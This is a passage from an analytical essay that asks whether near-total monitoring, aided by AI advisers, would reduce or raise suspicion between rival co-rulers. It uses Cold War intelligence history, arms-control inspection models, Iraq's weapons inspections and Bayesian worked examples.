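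Monitoring could make this last error worse. If Brandt knows that Adler hears everything he says, he may feel sure that Adler knows he is harmless. He won't think to explain the file, and Adler will wonder why he hasn't.

### The border air base of 1935

In the 1920s and 1930s, American officers prepared plans for wars against many countries, including friendly ones. War Plan Red was for a war with the British Empire and included conquering Canada. The Secretaries of War and the Navy approved it, but it never went to the president or to Congress. Some closely related testimony became public in 1935, though the plan itself stayed secret that year.

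Galen Roger Perras writes in Donaghy and Carroll's *In the National Interest* that a committee of the House of Representatives held closed hearings in February 1935 on a proposed air base near the Great Lakes. One officer told the committee that British aircraft could fly by way of Labrador to bomb American cities. General Andrews doubted that Canada would join a coalition against the United States, but pointed out that if it did, bombers from the new base could hit Toronto and Montreal. Another officer said that if Canada could not stop a hostile power from using its territory, the United States would have to. These officers were worried about a third party, but their plans involved military action on Canadian territory.

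In April the Government Printing Office published the testimony by mistake. Roosevelt (1935), in *Letters Regarding the Perpetuation Peace and Friendship with Canada*, told the committee's chairman that the officers' remarks did not represent American policy, and that none of the government's plans envisaged a change in its friendly relations with any country. His Secretary of War, George Dern, added that the officers had given personal opinions and would have spoken less freely had they expected publication. This was a weak defence, because people value intercepts for showing what someone says when he thinks nobody is listening. Roosevelt's assurance was also untrue, since War Plan Red was in the files, though he may not have known about it. A Canadian who could read everything in the War Department would have had more cause for alarm than one who read only the leak and the president's letter.

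One general had worried that an openly military base would seem to abandon the old principle that the Canadian border needed no defence, and the bill described the base as an intermediate station for transcontinental flights. According to *Chairman Rebuked*, a press report from May 1935, the reference to this "camouflaged" section apparently annoyed Roosevelt most. The disguise may have been meant to spare Canadian feelings, but it made things worse because it looked like evidence of bad intent.

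Canadians interpreted the same pages very differently. Newspapers mostly made fun of them. General McNaughton, the head of the army, had long feared that the United States would occupy part of Canada in a war with Japan, and he thought the testimony foreshadowed "an American protectorate over Canada". Prime Minister Bennett was largely unmoved and offered him a handful of new warplanes. O.D. Skelton, the senior official in the foreign ministry and usually well disposed to the Americans, was amused at first. But in 1934 he had supported letting American bombers fly across Canada to Alaska, and he now decided that the US Army Air Corps had deliberately forced Canada's hand. The leak led him to reinterpret an event he had already judged harmless, and a ruler with a complete archive of his partners' conduct could reinterpret years of it in the same way.

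No crisis followed, and the two countries signed a trade deal soon after Canada's election that October. But Canada had little to gain by striking first and no prospect of winning if it did. So although the case shows how suspicion can grow among friends, it doesn't tell us how Adler would behave if he thought he had until Thursday.

### Seven days to the Rhine

The two alliances of the Cold War could have destroyed each other, so their plans are a closer match. In November 2005 Poland's defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, published the map of Seven Days to the River Rhine, a 1979 exercise by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. According to a Guardian report carried by Dawn, red mushroom clouds marked Soviet nuclear strikes on Bonn, Hamburg, Munich, Brussels and other Western cities, and blue ones marked the strikes planners expected from NATO on Warsaw and Prague. The Pact's armies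 aimed to reach the French border within a week.

On paper, all this was a response to a NATO attack. Sikorski mocked the idea of a "counter" attack that would reach the Atlantic. A senior Polish officer, Waldemar Wojcik, replied in effect that both sides had done the same, since the Pentagon had shown him mirror-image maps in 2001. Journalists disagreed about what the document was. O'Sullivan wrote in *Europe Must Face Ugly Truths of Communist Past* that the world had now seen exactly how the Soviet Union intended to fight a nuclear war in Europe, while The New York Sun's *World War III Seen Through Soviet Eyes* described a limited war game rather than a full invasion plan.

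However, an exercise can reveal much about real plans. In *An operational map of the Polish Coastal Front 1970*, Nielsen, Svenningsen and colleagues (2016) retell how Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish officer, designed an exercise for 1969 so close to the actual Soviet war plans that Moscow recalled the copies to be destroyed. They also find that the 1979 exercise had almost identical deployments to a 1970 Polish plan for an offensive through northern Germany and Denmark, and the same operational logic. The attack in the 1979 exercise therefore followed a design about ten years old.

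Other exercise papers also begin with defence and move to an offensive. Pałka (2017), in *The Third World War as Envisaged by Polish Generals*, found that in exercise scenarios from around 1960 the West always struck first, yet the Polish staff practised almost nothing but offensives. During 1960 the planners raised one front's allotment of nuclear warheads from 70 to 120. A Polish exercise directive from June 1979, in Wilson Center's *Operational Directive from a Military Exercise* (2011), begins with the defence of East Germany and moves to an advance across West Germany, with specific villages as objectives.

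The Warsaw Pact's planners may well have believed that their war plans were defensive, though the plans were extremely dangerous to anyone they suspected. The National Security Archive (2005), in its introduction to Warsaw Pact documents, reports that from the 1960s the Pact planned to attack deep into Western Europe and to use nuclear weapons first, apparently to pre-empt NATO aggression. The planners' fear came partly from the memory of Germany's surprise attack in June 1941, although the archive gives more weight to the Marxist-Leninist belief that capitalist states were irreconcilable enemies. Only political leaders could order the attack, and they never tried to carry out the plans.

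Western governments learned this before 2005. Kukliński passed the 1970 map to the CIA, and American officials followed the Pact's exercises through secret reports such as the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Training Exercise* (1978). From these sources they learned what the Pact was preparing to do if war came, but much less about whether Moscow wanted one.

### Fear or ambition?

Jervis (2001) argued in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that conduct alone rarely reveals a rival's motives, because fear of loss and hope of gain lead to the same hostile acts. After the Cold War, historians could look for those motives in the archives. If the conflict had been a security dilemma, both sides' private papers should show leaders who deeply feared each other and were willing to settle for what they had. Each side could then have avoided much of the conflict by reading the other's papers, which is roughly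 what near-total monitoring would allow.

The Soviet archives had not revealed any serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. But Soviet armies in Europe were organised for an offensive, so Western leaders had to assume the worst, and the United States built up its nuclear forces in response. Jervis thinks a defensive posture would have served the Soviet Union better. The offensive posture lasted because few civilian leaders knew much about it and Brezhnev did not want to challenge the military.

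But Jervis, the scholar best known for the security dilemma, did not think it had caused the Cold War. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls reading the article three or four times before he realised this. Soviet leaders were unwilling to risk what they had to get more, but they did want more and expected history to provide it. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was. Since they couldn't, they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever possible. At best, Jervis concluded, the root of the conflict was a clash between social systems. Better information does not help with what he called a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but neither can have it, for instance because each feels safe only with the larger army.

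Reading Stalin's mail in 1945 would have made Washington more worried, with good reason. In letters that year to his foreign minister, Molotov, he treated the Americans and the British as enemies at heart, and he needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home.

Another problem is that a plan can look defensive or offensive depending on how far back one follows the planner's reasons. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 looks defensive if he was worried about an American attack on Cuba or the Soviet Union. Later research suggested that he wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks offensive. But according to Jervis, he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and prop up East Germany, which looks defensive again. In the same way, Adler might discover that Brandt wants the power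 to ground his drones so that he can win a budget dispute, and that he wants the money because he is afraid of falling behind Adler. Adler might have only an afternoon to sort through these reasons, far less than the decades historians have had to argue about Khrushchev's.

### Would the whole record be more reassuring?

A supporter of monitoring could reply that these problems come from seeing too little. A leaked plan shows what Brandt could do to Adler. The full record might show that Brandt's deputy wrote it after Adler's night exercise, that Brandt sent it back with objections, and that he passed up a good chance to use it last spring. System logs could show whether Brandt ever opened the file, which would address Adler's tendency to assume that one person directs everything Brandt's ministry does.

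Cold War records contain a lot of doubt and restraint. The National Security Archive found East European officials who thought that plans for nuclear war were futile, and a Polish leader who warned his allies not to imagine themselves drinking coffee in Paris five or six days into such a war. Jervis thinks that during the missile crisis Kennedy probably conceded more than he had to and Khrushchev probably demanded less than he could have got, because both dreaded what would happen if they failed to agree. Someone listening to either man in private would probably have found him less frightening than someone who could see only his missiles.

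Yet in at least one case, leaders remained fearful after their spies obtained evidence that should have reassured them. East German agents obtained NATO's war plans, which were essentially defensive. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, East German and Soviet leaders saw the plans as cover for a coming first strike. Their fear peaked in 1983, when Soviet intelligence was already searching for signs of such an attack under Operation RYAN. The National Security Archive blames the misreading on the leaders' ideology, which held that a capitalist alliance could not be purely defensive.

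This is strong evidence against the idea that access by itself calms people, but it doesn't fully test total monitoring, because the spies had planning papers but could not listen to Western leaders talking in private. A well-placed human source may also have done some good. Rainer Rupp, East Germany's top agent at NATO headquarters, recalls in The Berliner's *The spy who saved the world* that he told his handlers he could see no attack in preparation. The magazine credits him with ending the alarm, though he is not a neutral witness to his own role.

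Private doubts are also weaker evidence of innocence than they seem, because plotters hesitate too, usually over timing and whom to trust. If Brandt knows that Adler is listening, he can voice scruples to mislead Adler, just as an enemy of Brandt's could plant a forged plan.

Even honest reassurance might fail if it arrives gradually. Another of Jervis's 1968 hypotheses is that people are more likely to correct a mistaken image of someone when the contrary evidence comes all at once than when it comes bit by bit, because they can explain away each small piece. A monitoring feed would deliver the evidence of Brandt's restraint one uneventful day at a time. If Adler found the plan, Brandt might do better to hand over the entire planning file immediately, including the drafts, the objections and the reasons for writing the plan. But that would show Adler exactly how Brandt meant to defend himself.

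## How far should a discovered plan change a ruler's mind, and would AI judge it better?

Suppose Brandt says nothing about his plan and Adler's system finds it. Adler has to decide how much the discovery raises the likelihood of a plot. That depends mainly on how many loyal colleagues keep such plans, which he may never have thought about.

### What one plan proves

This example uses invented numbers. Before the discovery, Adler thinks there is a 5% chance that Brandt is plotting against him. He assumes that 95% of plotters have a plan for removing a colleague, and that 60% of loyal colleagues have one too, for their own protection.

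Among 10,000 hypothetical men in Brandt's position, 500 are plotters, and 475 of those hold a plan. The other 9,500 are loyal, but 5,700 of them also hold a plan. Only 475 of the 6,175 men with plans are therefore plotters, so finding a plan should raise Adler's suspicion from 5% to just 7.7%. A thorough search that finds nothing should change his suspicion more, lowering it from 5% to 0.7%, because only 25 of the 3,825 men without plans are plotters.

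If Adler wrongly thinks only 5% of loyal colleagues hold such plans, he would expect 475 loyal men with plans alongside the 475 plotters, so the same file would raise his suspicion to 50%.

| Share of loyal colleagues Adler thinks hold a plan | Suspicion after finding one | Suspicion after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

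The two sets of payoffs used earlier gave strike thresholds of 33% and 6.7%. At the 33% threshold, Adler strikes over the file only if he thinks fewer than 10% of loyal colleagues have one, which is far below the correct figure of 60%. At the 6.7% threshold, he strikes if he thinks fewer than 70% do, so he would strike Brandt even if he knew the correct figure.

Nobody knows the real share. The American plans for wars against friendly countries suggest that it is high among military staffs, whose job is to write such plans. It may be lower among individual rulers, but an AI system that can draft a plan overnight would probably raise it.

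The plan can also lower the threshold. If it reveals a weakness that would make a surprise attack worse for Adler than he had realised, his loss l goes up. With g at 0.5, raising l from 1 to 6 would lower the threshold from 33% to 7.7%, which equals his probability after a correct reading of the plan.

### Why correct readings don't raise suspicion on average

Before he searches, Adler has a 62% chance of ending up at 7.7% and a 38% chance of ending up at 0.7%. The weighted average is 5%, which is where he started. The same holds for any evidence he reads correctly. If he could predict that a search would leave him more suspicious on average, he would already have grounds to be more suspicious.

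A search can make a ruler more suspicious on average if he underestimates how many loyal colleagues hold plans. If he thinks only 5% of them do, his suspicion of a colleague jumps from 5% to 50% whenever he finds a plan. Since he finds one 62% of the time, the search raises his average suspicion to about 31%.

But even a ruler who interprets all the evidence correctly may attack, because his suspicion can still cross the threshold at which he strikes. With a threshold of 6.7%, Adler would have kept the peace if he had never looked. Once he looks, he strikes 62% of the time, and 92% of those strikes hit a loyal colleague.

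If he starts at 10% instead, he is already above the threshold and will strike unless something changes his mind. A search finds no plan about 37% of the time, and his suspicion then falls to 1.4%. If it finds one, his suspicion rises to 15%, but he was going to strike anyway. Monitoring is therefore most dangerous for rulers who trust each other just enough not to strike, because a discovered plan can push them over the threshold. It is most useful for those about to fight, because finding nothing can bring them back below it.

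Correct readings can raise a trusting ruler's suspicion past a given threshold only so often. Adler starts at 5%, and correct readings must leave his average at 5%, so he can end up at 33% or more in at most about 15% of cases. This holds for any monitoring system, however many files it opens. For a threshold of 6.7%, the limit is about 75%, which is hardly any protection.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a similar model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which players receive imperfect signals about each other's character before choosing between peace and attack. Kydd concluded that tragic conflicts between states that only want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, and that better information makes them rarer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game is an exception, in which private misreadings lead to lasting conflict.

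### Why a middling signal can be worst

Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit Fearon's 2020 working paper *Coups, police shootings, and nuclear war* with the idea that "so-so signals are worst". The search for plans works the same way. Suppose Adler's threshold is 33% and he knows the true share of loyal colleagues who hold plans. If none of them do, a plan proves a plot, and he attacks no one loyal. If 9% do, finding a plan raises his suspicion to about 36%, so he strikes, and about 9% of all searches end in an attack on a loyal colleague. If 60% do, finding a plan doesn't lead him to strike. Needless attacks become more common as the share rises towards 10%, then stop. With the lower threshold, they peak when the share is just below 70%, where about two-thirds of all searches end in an attack on someone loyal.

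A policeman who meets a man holding a phone on the street faces much the same problem. He can recognize the phone in daylight and can't see anything to shoot at in total darkness, but at dusk he can see just enough that he might mistake the phone for a gun and shoot.

The result holds only for some payoffs, and a signal that Adler ignores doesn't protect him from a real plotter. But the result means that improving a poor monitoring system could cause more needless attacks before it causes fewer. A ruler who dismissed his spies' reports as gossip might start to act on them once they were right fairly often.

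### From a million citizens to two colleagues

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better AI will not get autocrats out of this middling range. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a cutoff for calling someone risky, and lowering it catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people. A better model can shift this trade-off but can't remove it, they argue, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour when they are watched, and officials distort the data.

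Their argument from rarity concerns whole populations. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people and ten of them are real threats, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is dangerous. Adler has only two colleagues to worry about, and thinks each has a 5% chance of being a plotter. If the same system flagged Brandt, the chance that he was plotting would be about 84%.

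The rare-events problem comes back if Adler wants to know each morning whether Brandt will move against him that day. A 5% chance spread evenly over a year is about one in 7,300 per day. A daily test that was 99% accurate would then give three or four false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 75 would be genuine. So AI could be quite good at judging Brandt's character and still be poor at telling Adler when to act.

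Anastasopoulos and Lian's point about adaptation probably applies more strongly to rulers than to citizens. People in authoritarian states have learned to use coded language and leave their phones at home. Brandt has an intelligence service to advise him, and he knows exactly who is watching. Once he realises that Adler treats written plans as evidence, he will stop writing them down, whether or not he is loyal. Suppose only 10% of plotters and 5% of loyal colleagues still kept a plan on file. Finding nothing in the safe would then lower Adler's suspicion only from 5% to 4.7%, rather than to 0.7% as before.

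The data also depend on the honesty of the people who supply them. In a dictatorship, officials inflate signs of danger when told to be vigilant and hide them when told to maintain stability. Vendors exaggerate how reliable their products are. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly switched depositors' health codes to red, which stopped them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Adler's head of security could also have a reason to alter the data, since a ruler who feels safe may not need such a large security service.

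The consequences of error differ more. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle they call "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens again. Their example is China's government, which dropped most of its covid restrictions in December 2022 after nationwide protests. A government can survive thousands of false alarms this way, though its people become steadily angrier. Adler might not survive even one, because if he has Brandt killed over a false alarm, he can't undo it, and Costa will conclude that he could be next. But Adler will get few enough alerts for people to examine each one carefully, which a state that watches millions can't do without creating a backlog.

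### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

The Soviet Union has already tried using a computer to judge whether a rival was about to strike, as part of Operation RYAN, or VRYAN, named from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a KGB computer model that went into use in 1979. About 200 employees fed it data, and it combined 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. Below 40 it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would have to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the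 country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

The model measured strength, and KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever became decisively superior. They therefore took a falling score to mean growing danger, whatever American leaders intended. An AI adviser that scored Brandt mainly on whether he could remove Adler would have the same flaw, because it would report rising danger each time Brandt bought more robots.

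Other parts of the programme looked for signs of actual preparation. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) lists some of the indicators that Soviet-bloc intelligence services considered, including unusually full government car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the transfer of historical documents to protected buildings. Many of these would have innocent explanations on most days. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, the KGB also required its posts abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. If a post has to pass on every alarming rumour, a single report hardly changes the odds of an attack. A reader in Moscow who forgot the rule would underestimate how often such reports arrive when no attack is coming, just as Adler underestimates how many loyal men keep plans.

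In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and that the Soviets took other steps previously seen only in real crises. It concluded that Soviet leaders really feared an American first strike in those years, and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". Benjamin Fischer's CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concludes that the war scare was real, as did the National Security Archive when it published the board's report in 2015.

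Miles argues from East European archives and the recollections of Soviet officials that nobody in power thought Able Archer was cover for an attack. The Soviet Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. The alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have most wanted to keep it in place. The claim that RYAN and Able Archer nearly caused a war rests largely on Gordievsky, and researchers have not found the telegram he remembered. RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made, and its designers did not settle their final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

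These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The board focused mainly on a Soviet fear of American superiority that built up over several years, and it admitted it did not know how far the computer model influenced the Politburo. It found no military plans tied to the model. Miles accepts that the period was tense but denies that the exercise set off a crisis. He has the better evidence about that week, although the KGB's archives remain closed to most historians. RYAN therefore doesn't prove that a machine nearly started a war, but its design does show how easily analysts can build their fears into such a system.

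Some of the Soviet side's monitoring probably did calm it. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, and it fitted Rupp's reassuring reports from NATO headquarters. According to an officer of the Soviet General Staff, the military listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's channels for releasing nuclear weapons and believed it would recognise a real order. These sources dealt with what NATO was doing, so their users didn't have to infer an attack from car parks or economic strength. This suggests that co-rulers would find a reliable view of a rival's actual commands more reassuring than an AI system's estimate of how threatening he is.

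It also helped that many people distrusted the machines. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet early-warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it as a false alarm, and the General Staff agreed at once. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a waste of time. The board suspected that Soviet leaders might have been more impressed, because most of them had trained as engineers and the model looked scientific. Modern AI is far more capable, and a co-ruler who relies on it for everything else may find its warnings much harder to dismiss.

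### Language models as judges of intent

A good AI adviser could still correct several of the errors that made RYAN unreliable. The main argument for using one is that it could read the whole record and would have no career or budget to protect. An intelligence chief who misses a plot may lose his job or his life, while one who raises a false alarm can often say that his vigilance prevented the attack. As Jervis points out, some officials also treat suspicion as part of their job. An AI system has no such incentives unless whoever trains or instructs it creates them.

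An AI system could also weigh evidence from different sources. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". An American who knew only about the KGB's hunt for signs of an attack would have had reason to think Andropov expected one. A system with both the KGB's instructions and Andropov's private conversations could have compared them.

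The AI could help most by searching the files of Adler's own ministry and counting how many of his loyal subordinates keep plans for removing a colleague, since that number determines how much Brandt's plan should change Adler's mind. It might well find that Adler has a plan for removing Brandt. Adler could also have it judge both plans with the names removed, to see whether it still rated Brandt's as more sinister.

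The American board's advice for human analysts would also suit a machine. In 1984, American intelligence firmly rejected the idea that Soviet leaders feared an imminent conflict. The board thought analysts should have set out each plausible interpretation, estimated its likelihood, and asked how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. For Adler, the interpretations might be that Brandt is plotting, that Brandt is afraid of him, or that a deputy wrote the plan and nobody read it. If Brandt is afraid and Adler rules that out, a precautionary drone alert could provoke the attack Adler wants to prevent. American officers avoided this kind of mistake during Able Archer, when they saw the Soviet alert and did not respond with one of their own. The board thought the officers were right but credited their instinct, since they had received no guidance about what the alert might mean.

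An AI adviser could also make new mistakes, such as counting the same evidence several times. Brandt's plan might contain a timetable, a map, a draft address and five other documents. If the system treated each as an independent discovery of the same strength, it would raise Adler's suspicion from 5% to about 68%. But all eight belong to one plan, so together they may justify little more than the original 7.7%. A program that adds up thousands of weighted indicators can easily make this error, and the amount of evidence would make its conclusion look more convincing.

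There is little evidence on how well language models judge intentions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that leading models reasoned in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates models' tendencies in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. But a model can reason in a sophisticated way and still be wrong about Brandt, so Adler would need to know how often it had been right about people whose true intentions later became known. Famous historical cases would be a poor test because the models' training data includes the outcomes.

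An AI's advice may also be inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites an earlier study by Sclar and colleagues of how irrelevant formatting details affect a language model's answers, and one by Shrivastava and colleagues of how inconsistent models' decisions were in simulated military crises. Both date from 2024, so their results may not apply to current models. Adler could check for inconsistency by asking about Brandt's plan in twenty different wordings. If the answers varied a lot, two rulers who watched the same feed might get opposite advice just because they phrased their questions differently.

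It also matters whether an adviser admits when it doesn't know. Suppose Adler's adviser tends to guess when the evidence is unclear, while Costa's tends to say it doesn't know. Given the same file, Adler's might report a plot and Costa's might say "I can't tell." That would often be the right answer, and it should leave Adler's estimate at 5%, though a frightened man may not find it much use.

Adler would also struggle to check his adviser's percentages, because co-rulers rarely attempt coups and a ruler who strikes first may never find out whether his victim was plotting. He would need a hundred or more comparable cases with known outcomes to tell whether the cases an AI system rates at 5% are really closer to 10%. His threshold for striking is 6.7%, so he should keep the peace at 5% but strike at 10%.

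## Does being watched make a ruler easier to remove?

Even if Adler's system assessed Brandt's intentions perfectly, it could still endanger Brandt, because the recordings that prove his loyalty also show where he sleeps and when his guards change. Arms control research has identified when this side effect rules out any agreement.

### The watcher and the watched

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree not to arm because inspectors checking for violations would also learn things that help an attacker. Such an agreement could usually get both sides the same result as an arms race at lower cost. The common explanation for its rarity is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

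The model has two players. Suppose Brandt might secretly build a weapon that disables Adler's drones, and Adler watches for it. In each round, Adler either attacks or offers Brandt a share of power. Brandt decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If he accepts, he then decides whether to work on the weapon, which takes resources and has a fixed chance of succeeding in each round. If the work hasn't succeeded yet, Adler detects it with probability τ, which is higher when Brandt allows monitoring. An attack or a rejected offer leads to a fight that harms both.

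Under an agreement, Brandt forgoes the weapon and Adler gives him a larger share than he would otherwise get. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter Brandt, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that Adler would rather attack than keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement. These requirements set a minimum and a maximum for how open Brandt can be. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, because any monitoring that would satisfy Adler would also make Brandt too easy to destroy.

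### A floor and a ceiling

For illustration, suppose control of the state is worth 1 per round and each man discounts the future by 1% per round, so permanent control is worth 100. Without an agreement, they fight at once and each can expect 40. Working on the weapon reduces Brandt's payoff by 1 per round and has a 20% chance of success, after which a fight would be worth 90 to him. If Brandt stays closed, Adler sees nothing.

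An agreement saves the 20 that a fight would destroy, and this is the most Adler can offer Brandt as a reward for good behaviour. Brandt forfeits it if the weapon succeeds or if Adler catches him working on it. Assume for the moment that monitoring gives Adler no military advantage. Brandt then stays honest if

0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 20 ≥ −1 + 0.99 × 0.2 × (90 − 40)

The left side is the reward he can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is his expected gain after paying for the work. This gives τ ≥ 0.31, so Adler only has to catch about 31% of attempts in each round.

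Each man must get at least as much from the agreement as he could get by breaking it openly. Brandt could switch off the monitoring and start on the weapon in full view, which is worth −1 + 0.99 × (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40), or 48.5, so the agreement must give him at least that. Once the current round is counted too, what is left can satisfy Adler only if a fight is worth no more than about 51 to him. A fight was worth 40 to him before he could see anything, so monitoring can raise that value by at most about 11 if the agreement is to hold.

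The table assumes that whatever Adler gains in a fight comes at Brandt's expense and grows in proportion to τ.

| What seeing everything would add to Adler's prospects in a fight | Lowest τ that deters Brandt | Highest τ that is safe for Brandt | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 10 | 36% | 100% | Yes |
| 20 | 42% | 55% | Yes |
| 30 | 50% | 37% | No |
| 40 | 62% | 28% | No |

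The floor rises with Adler's advantage because a stronger Adler demands a larger share, which leaves Brandt with less to lose by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gives the watcher no advantage, an agreement is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, Adler would learn of an attempt to cheat immediately and could respond exactly as he would have without an agreement. The agreement therefore puts him at no military disadvantage, and it spares both men a fight.

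The proof assumes that rounds are short, so little arming happens before the watcher can react. In the example, even perfect monitoring fails if Brandt has more than about a 42% chance of finishing the weapon within one round. Staying below that threshold would be hard if an AI system could write and launch a crippling cyberattack in an afternoon. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest number would not change their results much, but that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, because an honest party might still be punished.

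How much the watcher gains depends largely on what else he can see where he inspects. Inspectors enforcing a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs have to visit a few large, slow plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, since the work is quick and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would learn far more about a country's defences from enforcing the second ban.

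### Saddam Hussein's palaces

Weapons inspections in Iraq threatened to reveal how Saddam Hussein could be killed. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had to establish whether he had given up his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He largely had. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), written after the 2003 invasion, concluded that his weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". But American intelligence couldn't confirm this from outside the country. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, and the inspectors learned about it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected during a family dispute.

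Inspectors had to search the presidential palaces where Saddam lived, because these were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work. They also had to investigate the Special Security Organization, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running Saddam's personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

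Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites. Inspectors faced standoffs in March and June 1996 at facilities of the Special Republican Guard, which, according to The Washington Institute, both protected the regime and oversaw the concealment of weapons. That June, Iraq agreed to give inspectors access everywhere, and the inspectors agreed to respect its "legitimate" security concerns, but the obstruction continued. Time reported that the UN gave up some of its rights to search the palaces in 1998, and that the Security Council restored them for the inspectors who returned before the war.

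Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding something, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own security. Saddam doesn't seem to have realised how his conduct looked. His aides told interrogators that he was convinced the CIA already knew he had no illicit weapons, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. Jervis described this mistake, in which people who aren't hiding anything assume that others can see that they aren't.

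Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without a trade-off between transparency and security, Saddam could have let inspectors go anywhere and there would have been no war. This is probably too strong. *Regime Strategic Intent* found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and meant to preserve the necessary expertise with as little foreign intrusion and loss of face as possible. Iraqi leaders had also come to believe that no amount of compliance would get the sanctions lifted. The pattern of obstruction doesn't establish why he resisted inspections, because the places where he was most vulnerable were also the best places to hide a weapons programme. The recordings are better evidence that he feared for his life, though they don't show that this was his only reason.

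Adler would face the same problem if Brandt refused to allow cameras outside his bedroom. Suppose Adler initially thinks there is a 5% chance that Brandt is plotting, and that 95% of plotters and 80% of loyal colleagues would refuse. The refusal should raise his suspicion only to 5.9%. But if he assumes, as many American officials did about Iraq, that someone with nothing to hide would rarely refuse, he will treat the refusal as close to a confession. Even if he assumed that 20% of loyal colleagues would refuse, his suspicion would rise to 20%.

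### Battleships and bare cupboards

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to what each side could see without the other's help. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to keep count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because conscription could expand an army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

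Inspections of this kind had worked in Germany after 1918, when the victors imposed them, but Britain would not accept them itself. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". He was partly worried about France, which relied on a British promise to defend it against Germany and would have seen from inspections that the promise was worth little.

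Co-rulers could have this problem too. If Costa feels safe because Brandt has promised to protect him from Adler, a feed showing that half of Brandt's robots don't work would frighten Costa and tempt Adler, even though Brandt has done nothing wrong.

The United States and the Soviet Union also mostly limited weapons that each could count without the other's cooperation. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded once satellites improved. The two countries accepted intrusive inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 only after negotiators found a way to protect other military secrets. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off look important, but we can't tell from it how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

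### Iran and the inspectors

Iran has accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, of helping the countries that bombed it. In June 2025, shortly before the first Israeli attack, Iranian media published documents that Iran said it had obtained from Israel. Iranian sources claimed the documents proved that someone had secretly passed Iran's confidential communications with the agency to Israel, according to *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* in the Israeli newspaper Ynet. Another Israeli newspaper, Israel Hayom, found no concrete evidence in the published pages (*Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, 2025).

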